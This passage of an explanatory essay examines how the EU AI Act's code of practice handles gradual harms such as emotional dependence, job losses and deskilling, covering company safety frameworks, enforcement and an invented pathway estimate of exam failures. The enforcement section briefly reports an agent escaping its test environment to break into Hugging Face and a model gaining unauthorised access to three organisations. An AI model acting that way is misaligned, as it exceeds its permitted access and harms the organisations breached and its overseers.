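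The code also suggests that at least 20 working days is enough for most evaluations, including test design and analysis. In the trial where Kirk's team varied a chatbot's warmth, the conversations alone took 20 weekdays. An evaluation on the code's timetable could measure a model's warmth, but it could hardly follow users long enough to see how that warmth affects them.

### Which indirect harms fall within it

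Every signatory must assess four specified risks:

- helping people to carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or to cause accidents;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" among large populations or important decision-makers.

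Signatories must also compile a list of other possible risks under the Act's five headings, which include society as a whole. The code's examples include the concentration of power and risks to public mental health, economic security, the environment, non-discrimination and democratic processes. The developer then examines each risk and decides whether it is systemic. The developer can therefore drop a listed harm before analysing it.

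| Harm | Wording that brings it in | Wording that may take it out |
|---|---|---|
| A company's chatbot covertly promotes a political view | Harmful manipulation | None, if it is deliberate and on a large scale |
| Users become emotionally dependent | "Public mental health" | "Specific to high-impact capabilities" |
| Employers hire fewer beginners | "Economic security" | "Stemming from the model" |
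| Cheaper requests raise total energy use | "The environment" | "Specific to high-impact capabilities" |
| Many employers reject the same applicants | "Non-discrimination" | "Specific to high-impact capabilities" |
| Doctors lose skill through using a polyp detector | "Public health" | The detector is not a general-purpose model |

Emotional dependence is probably the most important borderline case. The trials that found early signs of it used models now well behind the most advanced ones, which a developer could cite as proof that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. The AI Office could answer that newer models increase the risk because they have better memory and converse better. The code partly supports that answer, because it treats risks that grow with capability as more likely to be systemic. Dependence also does not fit well under the specified risk of manipulation,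 since a chatbot that flatters people because they rated flattery highly is not carrying out anyone's strategy.

Job losses are more clearly linked to capability, because a model that can complete a whole task replaces more junior work than one that drafts a paragraph. But the phrase "stemming from the model" is hard to apply to them, because each developer could argue, like the four suppliers in the regional example, that a competitor's model would have eliminated the same jobs.

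A slow harm can still count as a systemic risk. The code lists speed as one sign of such a risk, along with chain reactions and damage that is hard to reverse, but it does not require any of them. A shortage of experts that takes a decade to appear and another to repair would lack speed but have the other two signs.

Even harmful manipulation, which every signatory must assess, may get the wrong kind of test. Developers must define tiers for the four specified risks by what a model can do. A persuasion test would fit that approach, but Velez's experiment showed that a chatbot can be very persuasive in one open conversation and still barely change opinions in ordinary use. Capability tiers would not account for how often people encounter an argument, which an assessor needs to know to estimate the harm.

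### The companies' own frameworks

Large developers also have their own safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and what they will do if a model reaches a given level. These frameworks were voluntary at first, but the code now requires every signatory to have one and show it to the AI Office.

OpenAI's first preparedness framework, a trial version from late 2023, tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced these with three categories and dropped persuasion. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its Model Spec (a public description of how its models should behave), limits on the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

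These measures might work well against a campaign that uses ChatGPT to write propaganda. They are less suited to gradual effects on users whom nobody is trying to manipulate, because there is no misuse to investigate. They also leave persuasion out of the tests that can delay a release.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a capability under its new framework only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. These criteria help explain what the framework leaves out, since a slow harm can qualify only if it is irreversible. A loss of skill that reverses once people stop using AI would not qualify, nor would loneliness that eases when someone finds new friends, even if either affected millions of people for years.

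Some experts praised OpenAI for publishing the revision and making the risk categories clearer, while others, including the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, had concerns (Fortune, 2025). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework again by August 2026 because a model had come close to its critical level for cyberattacks. Little suggests, then, that persuasion prompted the rewrite.

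Anthropic left persuasion out of the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, explaining that the capability was not yet understood well enough to make commitments about. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, with a threshold for models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Anthropic's reason is honest, but it applies to most second-order harms, and a company that waits until it understands an effect before committing to assess it has little reason to find out more.

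None of these versions had a category for lost jobs or emotional dependence, though the companies do study both. Anthropic publishes data on how much people use Claude to automate work, and OpenAI helped run the first large trial of dependence. In October 2025, OpenAI also announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. Such a test can find replies that encourage reliance, but it cannot show whether users come to rely on the model.

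OpenAI has signed the EU code, so it has to assess harmful manipulation for the AI Office even if its own framework doesn't track it. It has no similarly clear obligation to assess dependence or effects on jobs.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 staff. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100.

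The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, which include assessing and reducing those risks.

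The Office has since focused much of its attention on two incidents from that summer. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. A Commission spokesperson quoted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) said the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments.

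In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) describes a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could begin in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. That dispute matters less for second-order harm, most of which begins after the public starts using a model.

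Nothing the Commission has made public about these requests mentions dependence, jobs or lost skills. Starting with break-ins that have already happened is sensible for a small team, but it means no developer yet knows whether the Office would accept a report that dismissed these other harms in a sentence. One small sign of interest is that the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which brings companies and civil society together to advise the Commission, discussed AI companions in November as a possible subject for its work.

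In an open letter that Uuk describes, three campaign groups and several researchers and members of the European Parliament argue that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build up the capacity to verify those claims. The TikTok case suggests that this might take a lot of work for gradual harms, since the Commission's findings on repeated videos came more than two years after it opened its investigation and drew on an analysis of about 20,000 videos.

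### Who should do the assessing

Even some people who want stronger protection from AI think the Act gives this work to the wrong companies. They would have deployers assess the harms of each use, but not expect them to study systemic risks.

Their main reason is that the model is only one of several things that combine to cause most harm. Whether an AI summary of a patient's notes injures anyone depends on the ward's staffing, whether the doctor has time to read the original notes, and what happens when the summary conflicts with them. The developer controls none of this and may know nothing about it. A hospital can work backwards from the injury it wants to prevent, but a developer has to start from a capability and guess where it might lead. People also use products in ways their designers never expected.

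Critics also argue that a company assessing its own product tends to choose tests its engineers already know how to run, which may explain why so much effort goes into measuring models and so little into watching people use them. Moving the work to deployers would not solve this problem, because a bank or hospital can also choose whatever assessment is convenient. These critics therefore want outside experts and affected people to take part, supported by public money.

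The EU already asks deployers for something similar in the fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. The Commission published a draft template for it in November 2026 and will take comments until 15 January 2027. Deployers will have to use the final version, so any question it included about changes in staff skills or applicants' behaviour would reach thousands of organisations. But Uuk reports that the template follows the structure of Article 27, whose six elements do not mention such effects.

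Deployers would miss two kinds of harm in particular. The first builds up across organisations, as in the hiring example. The second arises where there is no separate deployer. When someone talks to ChatGPT at home, OpenAI is both developer and deployer, and only OpenAI can study the conversation. So even if deployers should be the ones to assess harms, the developer of a popular chatbot has to assess its users' wellbeing.

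Other critics accept that developers should assess systemic risk but think the EU reads the term too narrowly. In March 2025, several members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act objected to a draft of the code that made it optional to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. They argued that a code could not narrow a law that legislators had already agreed on. The final code requires signatories to consider these risks but still allows them to decide that the risks are not systemic.

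The experts who led the drafting defend the narrow reading in a statement published with the chapter. They wrote the chapter assuming that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. They regard the link to the most advanced capabilities as the core of the legal definition, and they want the Commission to confirm that the duties apply only to risks specific to those capabilities. Otherwise, they warn, the computing threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, most of them no longer advanced.

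Their concern about numbers is reasonable, given that the unit evaluating these models has 36 people. A narrow definition also leaves some harms to other laws, such as the Digital Services Act for large platforms and product safety law for medical devices. But the Act could limit the duty to a few companies without also limiting which of their models' effects count. A developer with hundreds of millions of users can afford to study dependence even if a weaker model would also cause it, and dependence is no less harmful to those users when it comes from an old capability.

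### Finding harms before release

Assessors can't estimate harms that nobody has thought of, and one way to find more of them is to ask people outside the company to write short stories about the future. In *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2024) had 119 news consumers, technology developers and content creators write scenarios about generative AI and the news. They then sorted the harms into themes and compared what each group had expected. This method can reveal effects that engineers overlook, because a journalist knows how a newsroom would respond to cheap articles, but it doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is.

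AHA!, a system that Buçinca, Pham and colleagues described in 2023, produces such examples in larger numbers. It combines the ways an AI system can go wrong with the people it might affect, and turns each combination into a short, unfinished story. Paid online workers and a language model then complete the stories with possible harms. For five proposed uses of AI, they described 4,113 possible harms, with more variety together than either produced alone.

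The researchers also interviewed nine professionals who work on responsible AI. The interviewees found harms on the lists that they thought they would have missed, but some worried that generating a list might replace thinking about the harms. Both points are relevant to the code, which requires a list of risks but leaves it to the developer to shorten that list. The test measured how varied the harms were, and nobody checked which of the 4,113 came true. Sensible people can agree on an effect that never happens, as the students did when they forecast the effects of the Glasgow supermarket.

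Pathway modelling breaks a harm from such a list into steps. The code requires a version of this as part of risk modelling, which involves specifying the pathways by which a risk might materialise. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) takes its method from nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers work out the chance of an accident from the chances that individual parts will fail. An assessor starts with a feature of the AI system, such as a capability or its access to tools, and traces the consequences out into society. The assessor also works backwards from a harm to the features that could cause it. For each pathway, the assessor assigns a likelihood band and a severity band, and records the evidence and assumptions behind them.

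Nuclear engineers can look up how often a type of valve fails because thousands have been in service for years. An AI assessor seldom has comparable data for a link such as "employers respond by hiring fewer juniors". The paper offers a procedure and a tool for carrying it out, but confidence in the resulting figures has to come from the evidence behind each link.

### A pathway with invented numbers

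Suppose a developer is about to release a model that can do all of a 15-year-old's homework, and wants to know how many pupils might fail an exam as a result. The figures below are made up. Each link in the chain from release to exam failure has a best estimate, and the true value could differ from it by a factor of up to 1.5 in either direction, which is fairly modest uncertainty for a forecast about human behaviour.

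| Link | Low | Best estimate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pupil uses the model for homework in most weeks | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| A regular user lets it do most of the work | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| Such a pupil learns clearly less over the year | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| That pupil fails an exam he or she would otherwise have passed | 8% | 12% | 18% |
| All four happen | 0.13% | 0.65% | 3.3% |
| Failures per 100,000 pupils | 128 | 648 | about 3,280 |

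The best estimate comes from multiplying the four links:

0.60 × 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.12 × 100,000 = 648

For each of the four links, the high figure is only 2.25 times the low one. Multiplied across the whole pathway, the high figure is about 26 times the low one (2.25⁴), so the developer cannot say whether the model would cause a hundred extra failures or three thousand.

The extremes require all four estimates to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are unrelated, some will cancel out, and the usual rule for combining independent errors gives a range from about 290 to 1,460. But errors in such a chain are often related. A survey that overestimates how many pupils use AI may also overestimate how much they rely on it, because both figures come from the same pupils' answers. A realistic range is therefore probably wider than 290 to 1,460 but narrower than the extremes.

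Even the wide range can settle some decisions. If the developer had decided in advance that 5,000 extra failures per 100,000 would be too many, the model would pass on every figure in the table, while with a limit of 100 it would fail on every figure. Only a limit in between would require better evidence before release. This works only if the developer sets the limit before seeing the estimate, since afterwards it can always choose one that the model passes.

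The pathway also shows where to intervene. Suppose a study mode that makes pupils try a question first would cut the share who let the model do most of the work from 30% to 15%. The expected number of failures would then halve, from 648 to 324. The harm would halve whatever the true values of the other three links, provided that the study mode did not change them. The developer can therefore estimate a remedy's proportional effect fairly well even when the total is very uncertain.

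The effects the table leaves out may matter more than the ranges. Because it covers only one pathway, it leaves out pupils who pass because the model explained something their teacher had not. It also leaves out pupils who never use the model but whose teachers stop setting homework because they can't tell who wrote it. An assessor who reported 648 as the effect of the model would be treating both of these effects as zero.

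Some of the links can only be measured in schools. *CIRCLE* (2026) proposes six stages for evaluating AI in the places where people use it. Evaluators first turn the concerns of people outside the technical team into things they can measure. They then combine field tests, deliberate attempts to make the system fail, and studies that follow people over time, using measures that can be compared between sites. In the homework example, teachers might worry that pupils no longer attempt hard questions, and evaluators could record how long pupils in several schools try each question before asking the model.

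CIRCLE is a proposal, and a fair trial would test whether it finds harms that ordinary tests miss and whether separate teams at similar schools reach similar results. Such a study would give the developer a measurement of the second link instead of a guess. Even an exact measurement would leave a lot of uncertainty, narrowing the widest range for the whole pathway from a factor of 26 to a factor of 11. The study would also have to start with a limited release, since pupils cannot form habits around a model they have not used.
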